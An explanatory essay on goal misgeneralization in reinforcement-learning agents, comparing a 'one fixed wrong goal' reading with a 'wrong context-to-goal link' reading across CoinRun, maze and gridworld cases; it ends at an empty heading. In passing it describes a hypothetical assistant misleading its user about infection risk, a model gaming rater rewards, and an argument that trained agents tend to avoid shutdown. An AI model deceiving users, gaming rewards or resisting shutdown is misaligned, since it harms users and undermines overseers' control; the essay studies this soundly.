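# Goal misgeneralization cases read as errors in linking context to goal

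## What goal misgeneralization is

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though it received correct feedback throughout training. In the best-known example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

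On the usual account, such an agent has learned one wrong goal, something like "go right", and pursues it everywhere. On a rival account, it can pursue several goals but has learned to match them to the wrong situations. Choosing between these accounts requires some background on how these agents learn and what researchers count as a misgeneralized goal.

### Agents, rewards and levels

Most of the known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent faces some state of its surroundings (in a maze, the positions of the walls, the prize and the agent itself) and picks an action. The state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which the designers have tied to the outcome they want. The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that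 it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

An episode is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the prize sooner.

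Many of these agents consist of an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. During training, the critic's estimates guide updates to the actor, but afterwards the actor alone controls where the agent goes. Both learn from the same experience, and either can learn to treat the wrong things as valuable.

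An agent that practises on one fixed maze can memorise the moves. To prevent this, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Its levels are procedurally generated, which means that a program randomly varies the layout, artwork and object positions in each one. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a limited set of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on the new levels as on the training levels.

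That test measures skill but does not detect goal misgeneralization. Procgen draws its training and test levels from the same generator, so if the coin is on the right in one set, it is on the right in the other. A study of goal misgeneralization changes the generator between training and test so that some regularity of the training levels no longer holds. Researchers call the new levels "out of distribution". Adding more training levels from the original generator does not help, because they all have the coin on the right.

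### Two definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the CoinRun experiment and formally defined the failure. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment but still behaves in a goal-directed way. They judge goal-directedness with a formula that compares how well the pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path with how well a rule without any goal does. The intended objective is the reward the designers trained on. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent now appears to maximise its behavioural objective. This is a proxy goal, because pursuing it must have earned about the same reward in training.

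*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low". This hardly matters when an agent walks past the prize in level after level. It matters more when an agent reaches the prize in some new levels but not others, because someone then has to decide how many misses count as a failure.

The other definition comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It requires that, in the test situation, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A system is capable of a task if it needs only a little extra tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, with no extra tuning, as doing the task well. Shah and colleagues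 call their account of capability provisional. They set no threshold for bad performance either, though Marklund and colleagues note that two of the paper's examples include a random policy's score for comparison.

The two definitions differ mainly in the capability condition. Langosco and colleagues would count it as goal misgeneralization if an agent walked to the corner of every maze and could not learn to reach cheese anywhere else without starting over. Shah and colleagues would not, because an agent that cannot pursue the intended goal lacks a skill. Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as a language model that learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

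Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that a system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. They also tie goals to settings, so an agent can have one goal in one set of mazes and another goal elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and stricter definition. It requires the agent to act optimally for the intended goal throughout training, and then to act optimally for some other goal across the new situations while doing very badly by the intended one. An agent that heads for the cheese in half of the new mazes and for the corner in the rest fits this definition only if one writes the condition into the goal itself ("cheese if such-and-such, otherwise the corner"). Real agents are rarely optimal at anything, so the definition is more useful for proofs than for classifying cases.

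### Lost skills and wrong rewards

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because its skills fail. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that follows a partner around a landscape to a series of coloured spheres. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. No goal explains that behaviour, so it is a failure of capability. When they instead gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated as well as ever but followed the partner into one penalty after another, scoring worse than if it had stood still. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially the more dangerous failure because a competent agent can reach much worse states than a confused one.

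The reward itself can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems were trained on people's ratings of their answers. The systems became more persuasive, so evaluators more often judged their answers correct, but the answers were correct no more often than before. When designers reward something other than what they want and the system learns to produce it, people call the problem reward misspecification, goal misspecification or specification gaming.

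The two failures can look alike from outside, but they differ in how the system scores on its training reward. A system that exploits a bad reward scores well, while one that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly because the reward was right and the system now pursues a different goal. This check requires knowing what the training reward would have been in the new situation, and sometimes nobody does. Shah and colleagues list the language model InstructGPT only as a possible case. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its makers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that advice.

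### Why training leaves the goal open

Correct feedback can produce a wrong goal, as Shah and colleagues show with a small example that involves no neural network. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and infers how much weight she puts on price, stops and flying at night. Alice first takes a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over one-stop flights at 4 (night) and 8 (day). Then she takes a non-stop night flight at 8 over one-stop flights at 5 (night) and 7 (day). Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three things, and stops most of all. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices equally well, and an assistant with those weights acts as if Alice enjoys expensive night flights. Among non-stop flights, it will favor the expensive night flights she likes least. Alice's examples were all correct, but she chose the only non-stop flight each time, so her dislike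 of stops was enough to explain her choices and the assistant couldn't tell whether she liked or disliked high prices and night flying.

Rewards in a game can also fail to distinguish the right goal from a wrong one. Training changes a policy only in response to the rewards it earns on the training levels. If two goals call for the same actions on all of those levels, policies that pursue them earn the same rewards, and nothing in training favours the right goal.

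Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, sort levels on this basis. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still fall short on the intended goal. Take a maze in which the intended goal is "reach the cheese" and the proxy goal is "reach the top-right corner":

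- Cheese in the top-right corner: both goals call for the same route, so the level is non-distinguishing.
- Cheese on the only path to the corner: an agent bound for the corner runs into the cheese anyway, so the level is again non-distinguishing.
- Cheese down a side passage: the two routes part, and the level is distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing levels in training may not prevent goal misgeneralization if training stops at a nearly optimal policy, as real training does. If returns range from 0 to 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimal return can therefore end with that policy. Friedl and colleagues prove that when there are no distinguishing levels, a training method that might return any optimal agent might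 return one that misgeneralizes.

Both results show what can happen but not how likely it is. This depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback during training. Chance can also matter because training starts from random settings, but the same behaviour recurred across runs in their experiments, which suggests that bias mattered more.

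### The cases and the question

CoinRun is one of four games in which Langosco and colleagues produced the failure. In their cheese maze, the agent trained with cheese in the top-right corner and kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. In a second maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, yet it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

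Shah and colleagues added more cases. In Monster Gridworld, an agent that needs shields against monsters keeps collecting them after the monsters are gone. In Tree Gridworld, an agent rewarded for chopping trees cuts down nearly all of them and then waits a long time for more to grow. The language model Gopher, after seeing worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables, asks "What's 6?" when a sum contains no unknowns. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that nobody set out to produce the cultural-transmission case, in which the agent follows its partner to the spheres. Researchers built most of the others on purpose, so those cases are poor evidence of how common the failure is.

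Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, then recorded which of two objects each agent went for. They asked whether one can predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in new environments, which is a broader question than misgeneralization.

On the fixed-objective reading of these cases, each agent learned one wrong objective, which explains what it does in every context. On the binding reading, the agent can pursue several goals, perhaps including the intended one, but learned to link the wrong goal to some contexts. Context here means the observed features of a situation that could determine which goal the agent pursues, such as the layout of a maze, the distance to the cheese or the presence of a partner.

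Engineers sometimes build a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes a goal $g$ as an input along with the state $s$. A user can send the agent somewhere else by changing $g$. On the binding reading, the misgeneralizing agent acts as if it had such an input, but its own learned function $h$ sets the goal from the context $c$, so the policy amounts to $\pi(a \mid s, h(c))$. The function $h$ is the goal selector, and it need not be a separate or identifiable part of the network.

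"Binding" is only a descriptive label for the link between context and goal, and the researchers who proposed the idea use other words. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that one of the cheese-maze networks goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, and wrote of "context-dependent goals". In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) suggest, as a tentative explanation, that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. In their simple environment, the agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable.

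## The case for one fixed wrong objective

The fixed-objective reading rests on the idea of a behavioural objective, a term that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The reading therefore holds if a single reward accounts for what the agent does, even if the network contains no stored goal and does no planning.

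### Agents and devices

Almost any behaviour fits some reward, so it helps to know when a system is worth describing by its goals. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people can explain a system by its mechanism or by its goals. Physics explains a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For the policy network in the go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. Orseau and colleagues describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to infer which description better fits the observed behaviour.

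Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. It uses the following quantities:

- $R$ is the intended objective, a function that assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. $R'$ is the behavioural objective, a different function of the same kind.
- $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode.
- $d$ is a device, meaning a policy written down as a bare rule.
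- $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ and $\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$ are priors. They give the plausibility of each candidate reward and each device before anyone has watched the policy act.
- $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that device $d$ would.

Averaging over all the candidates gives two mixtures, in which $R$ stands for each candidate reward in turn:

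$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The first is the probability of seeing $\tau$ if all one knows is that the policy pursues some goal. The second is the probability of seeing it if the policy pursues none. A policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. To find out which goal it pursues, one computes the posterior:

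$$\eta_{\rm agt}(R \mid \tau) = \frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R)\;p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}.$$

A candidate reward gets more weight if it was plausible to begin with and if an agent pursuing it would probably have taken this path. The candidate with the most weight is the best guess at $R'$.

This posterior concerns one trajectory, and the fixed-objective reading makes a stronger claim, that the same $R'$ explains the trajectories in every level. For $n$ levels the corresponding posterior is, up to a constant factor,

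$$\eta_{\rm agt}(R \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) \propto \eta_{\rm agt}(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{\rm agt}(\tau_i \mid R).$$

Now one reward has to make all the paths probable, and a few paths that are very unlikely under it can be enough to reject it. The definition of goal misgeneralization does not require a single reward to fit every path. An agent that ran straight to the cheese in some mazes and straight to the corner in others would look goal-directed in each maze, and it would meet the definition if it missed the cheese often enough.

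### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested their formula on a 20 by 20 grid with walls. They used a script to generate paths that imitate four kinds of policy, rather than training an agent, and started each path from a random square. The "in-distribution" paths take the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. The "goal misgeneralization" paths take the shortest route to that same place even though the goal has moved. The "capability failure" paths wander at random for 50 steps unless they happen on one memorised route, which they then follow to the goal. The "robust" paths take the shortest route to the goal wherever it is.

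Each candidate reward gave 1 for reaching a particular square and 0 otherwise. The candidates covered every accessible square and the true goal square, all with equal prior weight. The devices were rules that chose a move based on the last move and the type of cell ahead. Both agent and device policies could make random errors. If agent and device are equally likely at the start, the probability that a path $\tau$ came from an agent is $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)/(p_{\rm agt}(\tau)+p_{\rm dev}(\tau))$.

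| Type of path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The agent mixture makes the misgeneralizing paths millions of times more probable than the device mixture does. Neither mixture explains the wandering paths well, but the device mixture does slightly better.

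So the formula can distinguish an efficient walk to the wrong place from aimless wandering. That is a fairly easy test, since the misgeneralizing paths all led to a single square, which was among the candidates. The check can't show which reading is right, because each candidate reward was a single goal square. No candidate valued two things at once, or valued the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others.

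Langosco and colleagues also left out the "switching prior", a part of Orseau and colleagues' original method that lets an agent change its goal along the way. Orseau and colleagues had scored a path that heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. With the switching prior, the path had a negative log-likelihood of 30.3 under the agent model and 64.5 under the device model. Without it, the agent model's score rose to 92.1, so the device model became the better explanation. A policy that changes goals can thus look like a policy with no goal if the analyst allows only fixed ones. Even the switching prior would not capture a goal selector, because it makes the chance of a switch depend on elapsed time, not on what the agent observes.

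### Why people find it convincing

The reading is attractive largely for the same reason as the go example, since "go right" covers thousands of CoinRun levels in two words. Anyone who accepts it must also predict what the agent will do in levels nobody has tried yet. A list of what the agent did in each level so far would fit those results perfectly but give no prediction for new levels.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend such predictions to an unfamiliar situation where a trained agent can either shut down or carry on. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited in training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent has learned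 one goal drawn at random from this set, and use that assumption to predict what it will do.

If a goal in the set favours shutting down, we can swap its reward for the shut-down state with its reward for another new state that the agent can reach and revisit. The altered goal is still in the set, because the agent visited neither state in training. But it favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward again and again, as long as it does not discount the future too steeply. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when $n = 9$.

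Krakovna and Kramar draw this strong conclusion from a few stated assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

This reading also explains why competence makes the failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring model is biased, better predictions only help the agent reach the wrong goal. Measures that usually help a system cope with new situations could therefore do harm. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues call the threat a "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal". The CoinRun and maze agents don't use a separate scoring model when they act,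 so dividing them into skills and a goal is a way of describing their behaviour.

Most retellings of CoinRun still give the agent one fixed wrong objective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the agent ignored the moved coin and went to the coin's original location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says it learned to "go to the end of the level", and *Institutional AI* (2026) says it learned to prefer a direction. These are three different objectives, although they send the agent the same way in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the agent "generally" ignores the coin and "often" skips it, but all three accounts leave out these qualifiers.

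Friedl and colleagues' strict definition also requires one wrong goal across all the new situations. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training distribution. One of their examples is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. "Say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" call for the same answers in training, so the system may have learned either goal. The two goals call for different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

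### One utility with several valued items

In the cheese maze study, Mini and colleagues found a network that turns aside for the cheese in some mazes, which an agent that cares only about the corner has no reason to do. This rules out a fixed objective with a single destination, but a fixed objective can include more than one valued thing. Someone who likes both coffee and cake may go to whichever shop is nearer without any change in taste. In a statistical follow-up to the study, Peli and Alex raise the possibility that the maze agent has a constant value for the cheese, a constant value for the corner, and time discounting.

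It is easy to work out what such an agent would do at the decision square, where the two paths part. Let the cheese be worth $u_c$ and lie $d_c$ steps away, and let the corner be worth $u_k$ and lie $d_k$ steps away. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, a prize worth $u$ at a distance of $d$ steps has a present value of $\gamma^d u$. If the agent expects to get only one of the two, it goes for the cheese when $\gamma^{d_c}u_c > \gamma^{d_k}u_k$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

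$$d_c - d_k < \frac{\ln(u_c/u_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of extra steps the agent will walk to have the cheese instead of the corner, and it is the same in every maze. Langosco and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.999$. If the agent discounts at that rate and values the cheese 5% more than the corner, it will walk up to 48 extra steps. If it values the cheese twice as much, the limit is about 690 steps, so in practice it always takes the cheese. This rule produces a real mix of destinations only if the two values are close or the agent discounts more steeply than its training did.

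The rule changes if the agent acts as though it could collect both prizes in turn. The maze generator leaves just one route between any two squares, so after the first prize the agent would have to come back through the decision square. Going to the cheese first is worth $\gamma^{d_c}u_c + \gamma^{2d_c+d_k}u_k$, and going to the corner first is worth $\gamma^{d_k}u_k + \gamma^{2d_k+d_c}u_c$. The first sum is larger when

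$$\frac{u_c}{\gamma^{-d_c}-\gamma^{d_c}} > \frac{u_k}{\gamma^{-d_k}-\gamma^{d_k}}.$$

For $\gamma$ close to 1 this is nearly the same as $u_c/d_c > u_k/d_k$, so the agent starts with the prize that offers more value per step. Suppose the corner is worth twice as much as the cheese and lies 20 steps away. With the same utility function, the agent goes to the cheese first if it is 5 steps away, but to the corner first if the cheese is 15 steps away.

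Mixed behaviour alone is therefore not evidence for the binding reading. A gradual change in how often the agent takes the cheese is not evidence either, because real policies are somewhat random. Both rules depend only on the step counts, so once $d_c$ and $d_k$ are fixed, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner should make no difference. Peli and Alex tested this prediction on the maze agent and judged that it failed.

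They also describe a more sophisticated utility that might survive. On every turn, the agent receives more value the nearer it is to the top-right corner, plus a constant value for sharing a square with the cheese. It discounts the future and has not learned that reaching the cheese ends the episode. The rule for collecting both prizes also requires that the agent has not learned this. Peli and Alex doubt that such models would hold up against detailed predictions, but they think the models "deserve a fair shot". A fixed utility would also be consistent with the coherent preferences that Brown and Young found in their maze agents.

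### Which objectives to allow

A defender of the fixed-objective reading could keep adding terms like these indefinitely. In the formalism, a reward can depend on the whole state and the action, so any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that gives 1 when the agent does what that policy does and 0 otherwise. The state of a maze includes its layout, so "the cheese in these layouts, the corner in those" is also formally a single reward function. Without a limit on which reward functions are allowed, the reading is compatible with any behavior and loses the firm predictions that made it attractive.

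The prior $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ has to set that limit by giving contrived rewards less weight than simple ones. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that halves a reward's weight for each extra bit in its description, but nobody can compute it exactly. Equal weights were good enough in the gridworld because all the candidates were equally simple. For other cases, Langosco and colleagues concede that it is "generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives" and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, they instead proposed an objective that fitted what they saw and acknowledged that others might fit too.

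## The case for a wrong link between context and goal

A single reward function that values the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others looks contrived. The binding reading describes the agent as having two ordinary goals and a rule for choosing between them, which looks simpler. On this reading, the agent can find its way to both the cheese and the corner, but its rule for choosing is wrong.

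### Families of tasks

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A game with many generated levels is closer to a family of such tasks. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined such a family as

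$$(\mathcal{C}, S, A, \mathcal{M}(c)), \qquad \mathcal{M}(c) = \big(S, A, p^c(y \mid x, a), r^c(x), \pi_0^c\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of possible contexts, and each context $c$ has its own task $\mathcal{M}(c)$. All the tasks share the states $S$ and the actions $A$, but each has its own reward $r^c$, distribution $\pi_0^c$ of starting states, and probability $p^c(y \mid x, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $x$ to state $y$.

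Hallak and colleagues' main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. These traits are the context, which stays the same throughout an episode. Hallak and colleagues therefore advise against simply adding them to the state, because that would break the process into disconnected pieces. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) uses a similar definition for contexts with continuous values.

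In the cheese maze, the context includes the layout and the position of the cheese. The agent's distance from the cheese changes as the agent walks, so the distance counts as a fixed context only if one measures it at a set point, such as the decision square.

The website cannot see its visitors' traits and has to infer them. Hallak and colleagues' algorithm groups past episodes into a few models, explores briefly at the start of each new episode, decides which model the episode belongs to, and then follows the policy for that model. If it classifies a visitor wrongly, it applies a well-learned policy to the wrong person. They bound the regret, which is the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the context and acts optimally. If the grouping has succeeded, the bound for one episode is

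$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}[T] + (1-\delta)\big(\zeta + \mathbb{E}[T_{\rm EC}]\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of choosing the wrong model, $T$ is the length of the episode, $T_{\rm EC}$ is the number of steps spent on exploring and classifying, and $\zeta$ is the loss from imperfect play under the right model. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so a wrong classification can cost the whole episode.

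Suppose episodes last 100 steps, classifying takes 5 of them and goes wrong one time in five, and imperfect play loses 2 points. The bound is $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times (2 + 5) = 25.6$. Perfect play would lower it only to 24, while perfect classification would lower it to 7. Hallak and colleagues kept the rewards the same in every context for this analysis, so their agent can be wrong about how its surroundings work but not about what it should pursue. But the arithmetic would be the same for an agent that picked the wrong goal, so more skill would help it just as little.

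### Value functions that take a goal

The other ingredient is a way to describe skill at reaching a goal separately from the choice of goal. An ordinary critic estimates the future reward from each state for one reward function. Earlier researchers had also built collections of "general value functions", one for each goal, with an invented reward for reaching that goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with a single function $V(s, g; \theta)$, which takes a state $s$ and a goal $g$ and has adjustable parameters $\theta$. In the simplest case a goal is itself a state, and the invented reward is

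$$R_g(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with no further reward after arrival. In a maze, the ideal value $V^*(s, g)$ is then roughly $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $g$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To reach $g$, an agent keeps choosing the action with the highest value for that goal, $Q^*(s, a, g)$.

Such a function can work for goals that were not used in training. Schaul and colleagues trained one on a grid of four rooms, using goals in only three of them, and an agent that followed its values could also reach goals in the fourth. The training had included the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals, and the network used the same features for states and goals. Skill at reaching places can therefore carry over to a new destination, as the binding reading requires. But someone still had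 to specify the destination, and Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

The CoinRun and maze agents aren't given a destination, so on the binding reading it has to come from the goal selector $h$. Let $h^*$ be the selector that the designers intended. In the cheese maze, $h^*(c)$ is "reach the cheese" for every $c$. The hypothesis has two parts. First, for each goal $g$ in the agent's repertoire, the value $V^{\pi}(s, g)$ that the agent achieves when it pursues $g$ stays close to the best possible value $V^*(s, g)$, even in new mazes. Second, $h(c)$ differs from $h^*(c)$ in some of those mazes. The two selectors may also differ in training, without lowering the agent's reward, wherever their goals require the same actions.

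*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes an agent's competence at reaching targets from the validity of the targets it chooses. Its planning agents propose their own targets, and a separate estimator can reject a bad target before the agent acts on it. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the two are fully separate, because judging whether a target is feasible requires an agent to understand whether and how it could reach it, which is part of the skill of reaching it. A network that loses some of its skill in new surroundings might therefore also choose worse goals.

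### Where the goal might come from

Dorn and colleagues studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. They call their explanation "implicit goal conditioning" because features of the environment take the place of the missing input. They wanted to learn which features lead an agent to which goal.

Their results are consistent with the binding reading but support it only weakly. If subtle features select the goal, an observer who has not found those features will see a mixture of goals with no obvious reason for each choice. The observer will see the same thing if the agent chooses partly at random. Finding features that predict the agent's choice in new levels would be much stronger evidence for the binding reading.

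Shard theory, a research programme that began in 2022, is one account of how training could create such links. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in only some contexts. Supporters of the theory give the example of a baby who gets a burst of reward from sugar. When the baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink, the reward strengthens whatever led to that, at first something like "if there is juice in front of me, reach for it". Later, when the baby has some picture of the room and turns around for juice that is out of sight, the reward strengthens the turning too. The resulting "juice shard" is strongest in situations like those that formed it. It steers the baby toward juice rather than toward reward itself, because thoughts of juice led to the drinking.

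On this account, there is no reason to expect an agent to learn one goal for every situation, because each reward strengthens a response to the situation in which it arrived. For example, Mini and colleagues studied a network trained in mazes where the cheese could lie anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. From the far side of a maze, heading for the top right and heading for the cheese mostly require the same moves. Inside the block, they often require different moves, and only reaching the cheese brings a reward. A network could therefore do well by heading for the top right from a distance and for the cheese when it is near.

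This also counts against the simplest version of the fixed-objective reading. An agent whose only goal was to reach the corner square would have missed much of the cheese in training, so it would not have earned the full training reward.

A goal selector picks one goal, whereas several shards can be active at once and, in the theory's metaphor, "bid" for different plans. Some shards may be little more than reflexes. A commenter on *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* pointed out that its account of the maze network similarly amounts to several motivational circuits that the context activates, followed by a step that combines their outputs. The post's author agreed, and had not been thinking of shard theory when writing it. The maze study is less independent of shard theory, because one of its authors helped to develop the theory.

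The theory is hard to test because it has no exact definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network, and no rule for how the bids add up. One of its claims also suggests that the binding reading might describe simple agents better than advanced ones. A shard that plans ahead can steer the agent away from situations that activate competing shards, as someone who wants to stay healthy might avoid walking past a sweet shop. The competing shards then receive less reinforcement and weaken. If that happened often enough, an agent that began with many context-bound goals would end up with something close to one fixed objective.

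Shah and colleagues define goals as context-dependent. They distinguish what designers want, the scoring rule the designers write, and the "revealed objective" that best describes what the system does. Because they define a goal relative to a setting, a system has "no unique revealed objective". This follows from their definition and is not a finding about networks, since a system that pursued the same goal everywhere would also satisfy the definition.

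They also warn that a system's goal may depend on features that never varied in training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant keeps booking restaurants even though it knows she would prefer a video call, and it misleads her about the risk of infection to persuade her to go. Tests before the pandemic would not have revealed the problem.

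The story fits either reading. The assistant may always have had the goal of filling restaurant tables, or it may have learned to do what Alice prefers in normal times without learning what to do in a pandemic. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of these fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. This would also help locate the cues a goal selector uses, if there is one.

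### Four kinds of binding error

A selector can go wrong in several ways, and the published cases suggest at least four:

- Wrong cue: the agent takes its goal from a feature that should not decide it. The cultural-transmission agent goes wherever its partner goes, although its own rewards show that the order is wrong.
- Dropped condition: the agent pursues a goal in all circumstances when it should do so only in some. The Monster Gridworld agent goes on collecting shields when there are no monsters left.
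- Default goal: the right cue is weak or missing, and the agent falls back on another goal. The maze agent tends to head for the top-right corner when the cheese is far away.
- Blended goals: several goals influence the agent at once. In Keys and Chests, the agent opens chests but also gathers keys that it has no use for.

Following the wrong cue is the clearest case of a bad link between context and goal. If only the cue changes, the agent should change its destination. For a default goal, the corresponding test is to strengthen the right cue gradually and see whether the agent switches to the right goal. The test has to hold the number of steps constant, because a fixed utility that weighs the prizes against their distances can produce a similar switch.

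A dropped condition is harder to tell from a fixed wrong objective. If the agent collects shields at the same rate in every situation, then $h(c)$ is constant, which is equivalent to having a fixed objective. The binding reading adds to that explanation only if part of the condition survives, so that the agent collects shields at a lower rate when it sees no monsters.

Blending raises a similar difficulty. One way to write it is to give each goal $g_i$ a weight $w_i(c)$ and let the agent choose the action that maximises

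$$\sum_i w_i(c)\, Q(s, a, g_i).$$

Suppose an agent gives equal weights of 0.5 to reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. One path scores 1 for the cheese and 0 for the corner, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.6 for each. The weighted totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent takes the third path, which neither goal alone would favour. Mini and colleagues mention that in some mazes their network reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. Blending the two goals could cause this, but so could a lack of skill. If the weights are the same in every context, the agent is hard to distinguish from one with a fixed utility over several valued things. A blend is a binding error only if the context shifts the weights in the wrong direction.

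A blend can be hard to measure, as in Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult to define a proxy goal for the game, so they counted the keys the agent carried. Their distinguishing levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. The count can detect excess collecting, but it can't distinguish an agent that values keys everywhere from one that values them only in levels with certain features.

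### What would count against this reading

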